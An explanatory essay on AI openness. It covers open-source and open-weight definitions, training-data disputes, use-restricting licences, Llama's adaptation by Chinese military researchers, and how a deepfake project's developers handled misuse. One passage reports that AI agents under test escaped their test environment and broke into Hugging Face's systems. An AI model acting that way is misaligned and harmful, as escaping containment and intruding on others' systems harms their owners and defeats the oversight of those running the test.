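# Does openness make AI models ethical, safe or just?

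## What does "open" mean, and what would it take for openness to guarantee good outcomes?

Open-source software is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers (2026) credited it with cutting development costs across their economies and helping researchers reproduce one another's work. Its advocates have usually also hoped that software anyone can inspect would be more secure, its makers easier to hold to account and its benefits more widely shared. Many people now make the same case for artificial intelligence. In October 2023 Camille François of Columbia University and two colleagues from Mozilla drafted an open letter arguing that openness is the antidote to AI's dangers, not a cause of them. More than 1,800 people signed it, according to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026).

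Whether the argument also holds for AI depends first on what "open" means, because the word refers to rather different things in software and AI.

### The freedoms behind open-source software

The idea is older than the name. The GNU Project began in the 1980s as an effort to write an operating system that its users would control. Its *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that make a program "free", in the sense of liberty, not price. The first, called freedom 0, is the freedom to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose". The others are the freedoms to study and change the program, to pass on exact copies, and to pass on modified versions. Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the text that programmers write and can read, because the file a computer runs is a translation of that text into machine instructions, which very few people can follow.

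In the late 1990s a new nonprofit, the Open Source Initiative, turned these ideas into a test for licences. Its *The Open Source Definition* requires a licence to allow modified versions, exclude no person or group, and permit use of the program in any field of activity. The source code must come in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* justifies the rule against excluding people on practical grounds, because the process yields most when the widest range of people can contribute.

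Both lists cover what users may do and set no conditions on the results. Freedom 0 protects harmful uses as fully as good ones, which its defenders consider a merit.

### Why a model is not like a program

To build an AI model, a developer first gathers data, often a large part of the public web. Training code then feeds this data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the output improves. The product is these weights. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of them, and the file can take up several hundred gigabytes. Someone who opens the file will learn almost nothing from it. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) that it looks like "a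 stream of data with a bunch of commas in it".

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel. People wrote the kernel line by line, others can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running program from its source code. A large language model picks up its abilities during training, in ways its developers often cannot predict or explain, and they struggle to repeat the process exactly.

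Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, found that the notion of source code becomes fuzzy when applied to a model. It could mean the training data, because training resembles the step that turns source code into a running program. On this view, publishing only the weights is like publishing the machine instructions. It could also mean the weights, because people who want to alter a model usually train the finished weights a little further on new data (fine-tuning) and don't need the original data. Both views have merit, and which one looks right depends on the change somebody wants to make. Adapting a model to legal vocabulary requires the weights but not the original data. If a document went into the training data without its owner's consent, however, Basdevant and colleagues see no trivial way to remove it short of retraining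 the whole system, which requires the data.

Open-source licences are also poorly suited to model weights, because they grant rights under copyright, and a file of numbers may not be protected by copyright. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Model Openness Framework* that weights are data and belong under open-data licences. They also cite a count of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which about 65 per cent of models and 72 per cent of datasets had no licence.

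### Layers, and degrees of openness

Basdevant and colleagues wrote up the work of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners in February 2024. They propose assessing the openness of each layer of an AI system separately, rather than asking whether the whole system is open. A model has three layers, which are its datasets, code and weights. A working system has two more. Beneath the model is infrastructure such as chips, storage and drivers, and on top of it is the product people use, with its interface, usage logs and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). They treat documentation, safeguards and licensing as attributes that any layer may have or lack.

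DeepSeek R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, shows how mixed the result can be. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) examines what the company made public.

| Layer | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|
| Training data | Private |
| Training code | Private |
| Code for running the model | Public, permissive licence |
| Weights | Public, permissive licence |
| Hardware | Type used for training disclosed; the model runs on commercially available machines |
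| Audit logs and performance records | Private |

Anyone can download R1, run it, fine-tune it and sell the result, but people outside the company can't look up which texts it was trained on, check whether a particular person's records were among them, or repeat the training run. People commonly call R1 "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate. This is typical. Nobel and colleagues found that the training data and training code for Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Llama 4 are also private, and that Gemma 3 and Llama 4 have restrictions on their weights. AI Central reports that the data and code for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Zhipu's GLM-5 are private too. The standard exception is OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, training code and evaluation methods along with the weights.

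Several schemes classify such releases by how open they are. An early scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman, which Basdevant and colleagues summarise, has six levels of access, from fully closed through staged release and various kinds of online access to downloadable and fully open. The G7 ministers settled on four tiers in 2026. "Weights Available AI" comes with weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI", which is R1's tier, offers the same files under a true open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, but developers may describe data that they cannot share for legal or technical reasons. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires them to share all the training data.

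### The dispute over training data

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It kept the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and listed what people must have to exercise them: the complete code for training and running the system, the weights, and enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The definition calls this detail data information, and does not always require the data itself. This exception for data that can't be shared has been disputed.

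What a developer must disclose depends on the kind of data. The developer must share any data that the law lets people copy and pass on, and must say where to get data that is public but not freely shareable, or that is for sale. If nobody may share the data, as with personal information, the developer need only describe it thoroughly. The Open Source Initiative's main example is medicine, where laws often let a hospital train a model on patients' records but forbid it to pass them on, so a rule requiring all the data would exclude open-source AI from health care. The Initiative's volunteers had also concluded that the code for training and data processing matters more than the data to someone who wants to modify a system.

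FOSS Force (2025), looking back on the Open Source AI Definition a year later, listed three main complaints: it didn't require open training data, the term "open source" might not apply to AI at all, and stretching the term this far could make it meaningless. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, made the first and third complaints, arguing that the public cannot reproduce the process that made a system without its training data. Kühn, who writes for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends software users' rights, blamed an early drafting decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. As a result, the standard was based on existing systems. Kühn also noted that the process left out the novelists, painters and musicians whose work is in the training data. Kühn did not claim to know that fully public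 training data is the only acceptable arrangement, and expected the question to take at least a decade to settle.

Part of this disagreement is about purpose. The Initiative has a good case if openness is meant to let people build on a system, because a great deal of useful modification needs no original data. But if it is meant to let outsiders check a system, Kühn's objection is hard to answer, since the developer's own description of a dataset offers little reassurance to an auditor who suspects that it contains stolen or skewed material. The G7 moved some way towards the critics with wording that, as the Open Source Initiative (2026) observed, allows developers to hold back training data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible. In June 2026 the Initiative launched a two-year fellowship to study newer models and build agreement on what the label should mean (Open Source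 Initiative, 2026).

Of the models that the Initiative's volunteers tested against the definition, OLMo, Google's T5 and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Critics accuse companies that still call such models open source of open-washing. White and colleagues use the term for promoting a model as open when it offers little transparency or little room for reuse. They distinguish between releases that lack important parts and releases whose licences carry restrictions. R1 lacks important parts, but its licence isn't restrictive. BLOOM, a language model from the international BigScience project, is nearly the reverse. The volunteers thought it would probably pass with different legal terms, but its developers gave up some openness on ethical grounds by choosing a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses.

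In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) suggested using the term "open weights" instead of "open source". Accurate labels are useful for describing what a developer has released, but they don't show whether it benefits anyone.

### From a release to its effects

People use "openness" to mean three things that are easily confused. It can mean the properties of a release, such as which files are public, under what licence, and with what documentation. It can mean the actions those properties make possible, such as inspecting, running, modifying and sharing. The four freedoms are all actions of this kind. It can also mean the effects people hope will follow. Basdevant and colleagues list fifteen of these hoped-for effects, including accountability through audits, research on bias, discovery of security flaws, stronger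 competition, and some recourse for people wronged by automated decisions.

The promise of openness is that open properties, such as published data, let people do useful things with a model, and that this leads to good outcomes. Either step can fail. Suppose a developer publishes the full training data of a model that screens job applicants. A researcher may now search the data for bias, but only with the money and computing power to handle a dataset of that size. Basdevant and colleagues warn that the cost of hardware keeps many people out even when everything is public. If the researcher does find bias, applicants gain nothing until somebody corrects the model and employers switch to the corrected version, and no licence obliges them to do so.

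Adapting an open model to one's own purposes can also have opposite effects. Nobel and colleagues describe both benefits and abuses of openly available models. In one study, Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malicious software and convincing phishing emails, on the open model GPT-J. Nobel and colleagues conclude that openness is an instrumental good, valuable for what it brings about in a given setting rather than in itself. EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-J, had made a similar point about transparency in response to an index that scored developers on it. It feared that a score would become the goal, when transparency is "a mechanism for achieving other ethical values, such as accountability".

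Openness could relate to good outcomes in three ways. It might be sufficient, meaning that an open system is guaranteed to be ethical, safe or just. A single open system that does serious harm refutes this. It might be necessary, meaning that no closed system can have those qualities, which a single well-run closed system refutes. Or it might be helpful, making a good outcome more likely when certain other conditions hold. One example cannot settle this last claim either way, so testing it requires comparing systems and specifying the conditions.

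Few people claim outright that openness is enough to guarantee good outcomes. The Open Source Initiative says that its definition does not enforce ethical, trustworthy or responsible development, and IT-Online's *What is Open Weights?* (2026) reports its view that open weights alone cannot guarantee ethical performance. But people assume a weaker version of the claim when they offer a permissive licence as evidence that a model is trustworthy. Openness can still help. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Columbia IGP recounts that Hugging Face could not determine the extent of the intrusion with closed American models, so it used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse and contain it. This depended on having skilled engineers available to use the model.

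The outcomes also need working definitions. A system is ethical here if the people who build, release and use it meet their duties to those it affects, including the people whose data went into it. It is safe if it is unlikely to cause serious harm, through failure or misuse, in the setting where people use it. The definition includes the setting because, as Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* stresses, nobody can judge safety from the model alone, since the safeguards and moderation around it also affect the risk. A system is private if people keep control over information about themselves. It is just if its benefits, its burdens and the power to shape it are shared fairly, and if those it wrongs have some means of redress.

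A single system can have some of these properties and lack others. A hospital, for example, might train a diagnostic model on its patients' records, with their consent, and publish the code, the weights and a careful description of the records. By the Initiative's definition this is open-source AI. Publishing the records too would make it more open but would betray the patients. The model might work well in the hospital's own wards, where nearly all the patients come from one prosperous district. There it is safe, and also private provided that the weights have not stored any of the records. A clinic across the city might then download the model and find that it misses the same disease far more often in its own patients, who hardly figured in the data. The hospital's patients get the benefit while the clinic's patients bear the errors, which is unjust, even though the licence is the same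 in both places. Openness does give the clinic a remedy that the Initiative had in mind. If it has enough records, computing power and expertise, the clinic can assemble records of the same structure from its own patients and retrain the model.

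## Can an open licence forbid harmful use?

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it then no longer counts as open source. The Open Source Definition bars licences from discriminating against "any person or group of persons" and from restricting use "in a specific field of endeavor". The Open Source Initiative's FAQ tells authors that they cannot stop "evil people" from using their programs, because "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". The Initiative explains the field-of-endeavor rule mainly as protection for commercial users, whom it wanted to attract. Both rules apply even where the law already restricts a use, so a licence may remind people to obey American export controls but may not write those controls into its own terms.

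The open-source rules against discrimination grew out of a licence for a circuit simulator called SPICE. In *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*, Bruce Perens recalls that the University of California had released SPICE on condition that the South African police did not use it. When Perens came across the condition, apartheid was over and the force had Black officers, who still could not use the program. The ban had no practical effect on the police, who had never needed a circuit simulator, but it obliged Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, to classify SPICE as non-free software. Perens then wrote the rules against discrimination into Debian's guidelines, which later became the Open Source Definition. The story is a good argument against symbolic bans, but it is less relevant to software that the banned party badly wants.

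### Stallman's case for leaving use unrestricted

The best-known defence of unrestricted use is Richard Stallman's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012). Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, points out that freedom 0 exempts nobody from the law. Fraud is a crime under any licence, so a clause against it would add nothing. A clause against torture would fail because licences depend on the state's courts, and a state that tortures people will ignore the licence or have the case dismissed. Clauses against private activities, such as experiments on animals, may not be enforceable either. Free-software licences rest on copyright, and Stallman thinks that using copyright to control what people do with a program stretches it dangerously, as if a book came with conditions on how readers could use the information in it.

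Stallman then argues that the result would be worse if courts enforced such clauses. People disagree about which activities are wrong. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and, not being a pacifist, would oppose a ban on military use. An operating system contains hundreds of components by different authors, and if each author added a ban, users would have to check every licence before each new task. Stallman predicts that most would give up and switch to proprietary software. Stallman also has a moral objection, which would apply even if the clauses worked perfectly. Neither someone who sells pens nor someone who develops a text editor should have power over what people write with them, even though some will write orders to torture a dissident.

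Stallman applies his point about enforcement to states, where it is strongest. Companies differ because they have assets to lose and lawyers who read licences. David Gray Widder, a researcher who had interviewed developers of a deepfake tool, argues in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* that a clause might not deter anonymous users but could deter a company. He compares licences to computer security, where no measure stops every attack and defenders try to make the worst ones less likely or harder to carry out.

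However, this kind of deterrence works best on people who were already being careful. Meshed Insights' *No To "No Hacking" Clauses* (2017) observes that a hacker who is risking prison will hardly worry about a copyright licence. But a company employee with an innocent purpose has to ask a manager what the clause means, and the manager will probably ask a lawyer. Open-source licences give permission in advance so that users don't have to ask for it.

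The worry that conditions will pile up applies only if authors write different ones. If they all adopted the same short list, users would have only one set of terms to learn. Agreeing on the list is harder, and Stallman's pen comparison is only partly helpful here. It suits a text editor, which has countless uses, better than a tool built for one sensitive purpose. It also leaves out people who are neither authors nor users, though they are often the ones most at risk. The Organization for Ethical Source, which promotes licences with ethical conditions, makes this omission its main complaint. It wants developers to consider the human rights of the people software affects, as well as the freedom of its users.

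### From "Good, not Evil" to the Hippocratic License

Douglas Crockford's JSON licence was an early attempt to restrict how software is used, and may have been partly a joke. In 2002 Crockford was publishing code for JSON, a simple format that programs use to exchange data, and chose the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. According to Protonk's transcript of a later talk, the American government was then pursuing "evildoers" in the war on terror and Crockford wanted to help, so Crockford added a sentence to the licence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil."

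Crockford told the audience that about once a year a lawyer at IBM wrote to ask for an exemption, because the company was fairly sure it would not use the code for evil but could not vouch for its customers. Crockford gave IBM and its "minions" permission to use one of the tools for evil, and the lawyer thanked him. He was less accommodating to others. When a contributor raised the problem with Debian, Koch (2010), in *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil*, relayed Crockford's final answer that anyone who could not tolerate the licence should not use the software.

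Fontana explains in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016* that lawyers took the sentence seriously because the licence doesn't define good or evil, so nobody can tell what it allows. Some people argued that no court would enforce it, but the Free Software Foundation wouldn't assume so and classed the licence as non-free. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects, had accepted JSON-licensed code for years. In October 2016 a member complained that the licence was putting off people who wanted to build on Apache software. The foundation then banned the licence and gave existing projects a few months to replace the code.

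Crockford eventually dropped the condition from the main Java version of the code, placing it in the public domain from release 20220924, but the old terms remained in other people's software. In *JSON license*, Roque (2023) found that 473 plugins for Jenkins, a tool that automates software building, relied on this code directly or indirectly, and only 104 of them used a free version. A vague sentence in a small component caused problems for hundreds of projects, much as Stallman had feared, and nothing in the record suggests that it stopped anyone from doing harm.

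In September 2019 the developer Seth Vargo tried withdrawing code instead. Vargo had worked for Chef, an American company whose software configures servers automatically, and had written *Chef Sugar*, an add-on that many installations relied on. Chef had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was being criticised for separating migrant children from their parents. DevClass put the contract's value at $95,000. Vargo took the add-on offline. In a notice preserved in *Chef Sugar*, Vargo cited a duty to keep the code "from being used for evil" and offered to restore it if Chef cancelled the contract.

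Systems at several of Chef's customers stopped working. The licence allowed anyone to copy and republish the code, so Chef soon put up its own copy, and the protest was no longer a technical obstacle. Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist (2019), defended the contract in *Chef’s Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors*. He called family separation wrong but did not think a company should choose among government agencies according to their policies. Four days later he changed course. Chef announced that it would let its contracts with ICE and the border agency CBP expire over the following year, and would give charities the equivalent of its 2019 revenue from them.

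Vargo got much of what the notice asked for, though Chef still served out the contracts. The pressure on Chef came from the disruption, the publicity and its own staff, not from the licence, which let the company keep using the code. Crist acknowledged that many employees had argued for a change over the previous year, so it is hard to say how much Vargo's protest accomplished alone. The protest also depended on things few developers have, including a customer with a reputation to protect and code that would be missed within hours.

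Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, wanted authors to have a legal right to refuse such uses. The first Hippocratic License, published in the same month, added one condition to the MIT licence, barring uses that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of underprivileged people. *The Great Open Source Divide* (Prakash, 2019) reproduces the exchange that followed. The Open Source Initiative pointed out that the licence was not open source and asked Ehmke to remove wording that might suggest otherwise. Ehmke answered that the fault lay with open source, which "specifically prohibits us from protecting our labor" from agencies like ICE. Boing Boing's *free vs open* (2019) quotes Ehmke calling the Open Source Definition "horribly dated".

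The Initiative's reply addressed only the name, but Perens addressed the merits of the condition. Perens argued that almost any serious activity harms somebody, including fighting a just war, enforcing a law, or releasing a free program that puts a competitor out of business. Perens concluded that a court would find the condition unclear and would be unlikely to apply it in a way that changed a violator's conduct. Perens shared Ehmke's aims but recommended pursuing them by lobbying for better laws.

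The next versions tried to fix the drafting. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell noticed in *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* (2020) that the second version let users adopt later texts posted on a website, but didn't say who controlled the site. Version 3.0 was a much more thorough rewrite. Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021) explains that the licence's drafters replaced the general idea of harm with standards from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two UN covenants, because most countries already accept them. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that "harm" means whatever the author dislikes, but the optional modules weaken it. One, for instance, supports the boycott movement against Israel, which brings back the kind of political disagreement that Stallman warned about.

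Version 3.0 also changes who can sue. Ordinarily a program's author sues, and the main remedy is a court order to stop using the program. People injured by the user have no claim under the licence. To win a negligence case, they must show that the user owed them a duty of care, breached it and harmed them as a result. Under version 3.0, a company that uses the software accepts such a duty towards people affected by its supply chain, so victims can sue. The Organization for Ethical Source says that no other ethical open-source licence does this. It also says that whether the licence is enforceable will remain uncertain until a court rules on it, and that a project which switches to the licence cannot bind people who received the code under earlier terms. If Vargo had adopted it in the week of the protest, Chef could have kept using the copy it already had.

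Hundreds of projects have adopted the licence. The Organization for Ethical Source no longer argues that the licence is open source, and says that it breaks the two rules by design.

### Behavioural-use licences for AI models

Developers of AI models have adopted conditions on use far more readily than software developers did. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed that people who build a system, or supply its data, should be able to forbid specific uses in a legally enforceable licence, as a complement to legislation. The resulting behavioural-use licences are usually called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. An OpenRAIL licence, such as BLOOM's, lets people share and adapt a model for any purpose it does not forbid, while a ResearchRAIL licence allows research only. Meta releases its Llama models under its own licence and a separate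 acceptable use policy, which bans military uses, espionage and weapons development, among other things.

In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argued that such licences needed a common set of clauses to avoid confusing users, with room for variation in fields like medicine. They also built an online licence generator with ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. In fourteen months people used it to write 308 licences. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), the group reported that the most popular clauses covered deception, lawbreaking and malicious software. It also found that the licences for BLOOM, Llama and Gemma ban harassment and defamation in similar terms. Conditions on AI models have therefore multiplied less than Stallman's spinach example would suggest, perhaps because a few large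 developers wrote the texts that others copied.

Adoption of behavioural-use licences rose quickly and then seems to have levelled off as a share of all models. About 40,000 software and model repositories used them at the end of 2023. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences covered 12.1 per cent of the licensed models, or nearly 80,000, while ordinary open-source licences such as MIT and Apache covered 61.5 per cent. An earlier count by the group had found a behavioural-use share above 20 per cent. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 19.0 per cent for AI-specific licences and 62.8 per cent for permissive ones, probably because it defines the categories differently. A student's experiment and Llama count equally in these figures, so they are weak evidence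 of which terms govern the models that people use most.

In 2025, the best-known developers were divided over whether to restrict use. Llama, Google's Gemma, Tencent's Hunyuan-large and the Falcon models carried restrictions, while Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi had releases under ordinary open-source licences. Some developers changed their minds. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion went from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back. The Allen Institute for AI dropped the restrictions on its Dolma dataset, which let it release the OLMo models trained on that data under the Apache licence. McDuff and colleagues think developers hesitate to adopt use restrictions because nobody has standardised the clauses or tested them in court.

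A restriction on use does little if it no longer applies once someone adapts the model. Behavioural-use licences therefore borrow from copyleft, the kind of open-source licence that requires people to share modified versions under the original terms. A company that builds an application on a restricted model may license its own code as it likes, but must pass on the model's restrictions.

In practice, developers who build on a model rarely pass on its restrictions on use. Jewitt and colleagues traced popular models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They checked that each project's code ran the model, then compared the model's licence with the licences in the project. Only 0.4 per cent of the projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind. Most had an ordinary permissive licence, so someone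 who picked up the project would see no sign that any use was forbidden.

The figure measures how often licence terms are lost, not how often models are misused, and most of these applications may be harmless. It also depends on developers having labelled their models correctly. Jewitt and colleagues calculate that a different choice of licence would resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts they found between models and applications, which suggests that developers treat a model like any other software component and don't read its terms. That would weaken the deterrent effect Widder described, because developers who haven't read a clause can't be deterred by it.

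Even people who know about a restriction can break it with little risk of discovery. A scanning tool can detect that a program contains restricted code or calls a restricted model, but it cannot easily detect whether someone is using the program to sort holiday photographs or to track dissidents. McDuff and colleagues suggest hiding marks in a model or its output to help trace it, and providing public channels for reporting violations, but they judge tools for checking compliance to be "severely lacking".

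### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024 Reuters reported a clear breach of Llama's terms (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army, described in a paper how they had fine-tuned a Llama model on 100,000 military dialogues. The result was ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions to support operational decisions, which they hoped to extend to strategic planning and command. Reuters identified the model as Llama 2 13B, while The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B, the name of a model from the previous generation. Two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft manufacturer wrote separately that they had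 used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

Meta's policy explicitly prohibited military use, so this case doesn't depend on what counts as harm. Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. Pomfret and Pang note that the company has few ways to enforce its terms once a model is public, and RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, makes the same point. Meta could not withdraw a file that the researchers already had. If it sued, it would need a court willing and able to give orders to institutes of the Chinese army, a situation almost identical to Stallman's torture example. It would also have to prove that it holds enforceable rights in the weights, which copyright may not protect. The use was discovered because the researchers had published their work, not because of the licence.

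The damage was probably small. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogues used to train it "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data that goes into most models. But a ban that did not stop a minor project by researchers who publish openly would be unlikely to stop a serious one conducted in secret.

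A licence is easier to enforce against a company that sells to the public, because the company has a name, a legal department and customers who might object. For other users, McDuff and colleagues expect developers to turn from legal restrictions to technical ones, and to try to make their models perform badly at the tasks they want to prevent. Stallman objects to developers dictating what people do with a program, but he accepts that they can decide what it is able to do.

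## How do open-source developers respond when their work is used to harm people?

Most open-source developers don't try to restrict use through the licence, so they respond to misuse in other ways, if at all. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with members of a project that was almost certain to attract abuse because it builds software for making deepfakes, which are videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. The researchers cite a 2019 count in which 96 per cent of the deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women.

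The project grew out of code that an anonymous Reddit user had posted. Its founder copied the code to GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence. No company ran the project, though it took donations. More than 500 people were often online at once in its chat server and forum. The researchers chose it because it was an extreme case and because its leaders had taken an unusually public stand on ethics.

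Widder asked the project's leaders for permission to recruit and wrote the invitation with them. One of the leaders posted it in the project's chat. Eleven people completed interviews, most lasting about an hour. They included developers, testers, moderators, hobbyists and people who made deepfakes professionally. All identified as male, and most came from the United States or Europe.

Widder and colleagues caution that people's accounts of themselves may not match their behaviour, and that open-source communities differ too much for one to represent the rest. Recruitment probably also favoured people on good terms with the community's leaders, who banned anyone openly seeking help with pornography. The interviews are good evidence of how fairly conscientious developers justify their choices, but they provide little evidence about the people who misuse the software or how many there are.

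### Why the developers did not restrict the software

The project's leaders had discussed two technical restrictions: a filter to detect and block pornographic images, and a visible or hidden watermark to identify a video as fake. They decided against restrictions, and members gave several reasons why restrictions would be impossible, useless or wrong.

Some developers blamed the licence. One leader said of the software, "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that." This is right about legal restrictions, but only because the project had chosen the GPL, and this leader had taken part in the choice. By the time of the interviews, the choice was practically irreversible because changing the licence would have needed the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project" anyway, by ending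 the supply of free help and ideas. But the developers could still have tried adding a filter, which the GPL allows. It also allows other people to remove the filter, so there is reason to doubt that it would have worked for long.

Others thought that deepfakes were coming whatever the project did. The original code had spread widely, rival programs existed, and one participant said that the genie was out of the bottle. A leader discussing the project's likely use in an attempt to influence an election said that the culprits would otherwise have found another app. Closing the project would not have ended deepfakes, since there were rival programs, but its work may still have made a difference. One developer's stated aim was to make a difficult area of computer science as accessible as possible, which makes sense only if the alternatives were harder to use or not as good. The developers of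 every rival program could also make the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible for a technology they were all improving.

A third group said the software was only a tool. One contributor compared the project to the people who make paint and canvas, and several mentioned Photoshop, which nobody blames for doctored pictures. The comparison is fair insofar as the program has legitimate uses in satire, film and art. But one contributor who made the comparison conceded that face-swapping was more powerful than Photoshop and could do more harm. Other participants thought the design of the software affected who misused it. One pointed out that people who want abusive pornography are usually not interested in how the program works and "just want the end result". At the time, they had to do a lot of manual work to get it. He thought built-in restrictions "would stop a lot of people already",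 though they wouldn't stop very good programmers.

A minor contributor even guessed that the leaders had kept the program difficult deliberately to weed out people with bad intentions. In fact the leaders were trying to make it easier to use and its results more realistic, which was gradually removing any protection the difficulty gave people. Several participants took comfort in the poor quality of most home-made deepfakes, and one expected the necessary hardware to stay expensive for some time.

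Some members defended this by arguing that the more deepfakes people saw, the less readily they would believe a fake video. That skepticism may well help against political disinformation, but it does much less for a woman whose face someone has put into pornography, because the video can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

The leaders' most practical objection was that users would move to a fork, a separate copy of the project that anyone may start. One leader predicted that if he added filters, somebody would copy the code without them and everyone would switch to the copy. Those users would then be outside the reach of the project's moderators and ethical guidelines. This argument is better than the others because it compares the likely results of two policies. It also weakens the case for deterring misuse by making it take more effort, since one skilled programmer can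 remove a filter and post the result for everybody else.

Still, the prediction that everyone would leave seems too strong. Users of a copy must find it, trust it and rely on a stranger to maintain it, and most of the project's members had no use for a version without a pornography filter. Nobody tested how many would have switched. Widder and colleagues recommend studying how long such restrictions last and what effect they have. That seems right, because the developers' own opinions on the matter conflicted.

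### What the project did instead

The project's leaders relied on persuasion and on choosing how to spend their own time. On the project's GitHub page, they explained the benefits of releasing the software and said they would not support non-consensual, illegal or unethical uses. In the chat server, just discussing sexual content could get a person banned without further warning. Leaders recounted banning people who asked for forbidden help, often after discussing the case privately.

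The main sanction against people who used the program to make pornography was to refuse them technical support. This had some force because the program was hard to use, and it fitted open-source principles, which give people a right to the code but not to its authors' labour. The rule covered all pornography, including the consensual kind. One leader had no objection to pornography itself, but he could not tell whether the person in a video was somebody's willing wife or a neighbour's child, and he did not want to spend his time investigating.

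Another leader acknowledged that refusing support had a limit, because people who use the software for such purposes "are not going to tell us". The leaders also passed up some chances to act. One sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, which a program sends to its developers when it fails. He accepted that he could arguably ban those users on sight, but he tried not to read what the videos were, and used the reports to fix bugs. "From my point of view, I want to make the software better," he said. Members did not fully agree on the ethics. Some thought it acceptable to make sexual deepfakes of a person without consent as long as nobody else saw them.

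The project acted partly because of outside pressure. After news coverage linked it to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub made visitors log in to see it, and Discord, which hosted its chat, banned some members. A leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. He also worked with GitHub to clear pornographic images from old discussion threads, and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page.

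A few companies thus quickly got the project to change how it presented itself and whom it helped, while its leaders felt unable to influence their own users. There is no evidence on whether fewer people made abusive videos as a result. The companies also seem to have been inconsistent. The leaders complained that a rival project, which apparently faced no similar restrictions, linked directly to a pornographic site for technical support.

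### Implementation harm and use harm

Widder and colleagues use this case to distinguish two kinds of harm. Implementation harm comes from faults in the code, the algorithm or the data, which developers can fix without changing what the software is for. For example, better training data may help if a face-recognition program makes more mistakes on dark skin. Use harm comes from what people use the software for, and better code does not reduce it. A face-swapping program can work exactly as designed and still be used to make abusive videos.

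Open-source practice is well suited to dealing with implementation harm. Anyone can read the code, and the project's records show who wrote each line, so contributors can hold one another to account. One participant described a closed deepfake app, based on the same original code, whose maker had hidden a program in it to mine cryptocurrency on customers' computers. In an open project, other developers would have had a good chance of spotting this.

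The same openness offers no comparable check on use harm. People can use the public code privately, so the developers seldom learn who is doing what with it. They also have no contract to cancel or server to switch off. Widder and colleagues contrast this with Google's decision, after protests by its staff, not to renew a contract for military AI that could have helped to target drone strikes. Google knew who the customer was and had a legal right to stop. One interviewee made a similar point about deepfake apps that process photographs on a company's server, where the company can filter what people upload.

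The two kinds of harm are ends of a continuum, because design affects use. Some participants recognised that a program will probably attract fewer abusers if it makes abuse hard. To make use as visible as code, developers would have to monitor what people did on their own computers, and some participants already regarded forced technical restrictions as an invasion of users' systems.

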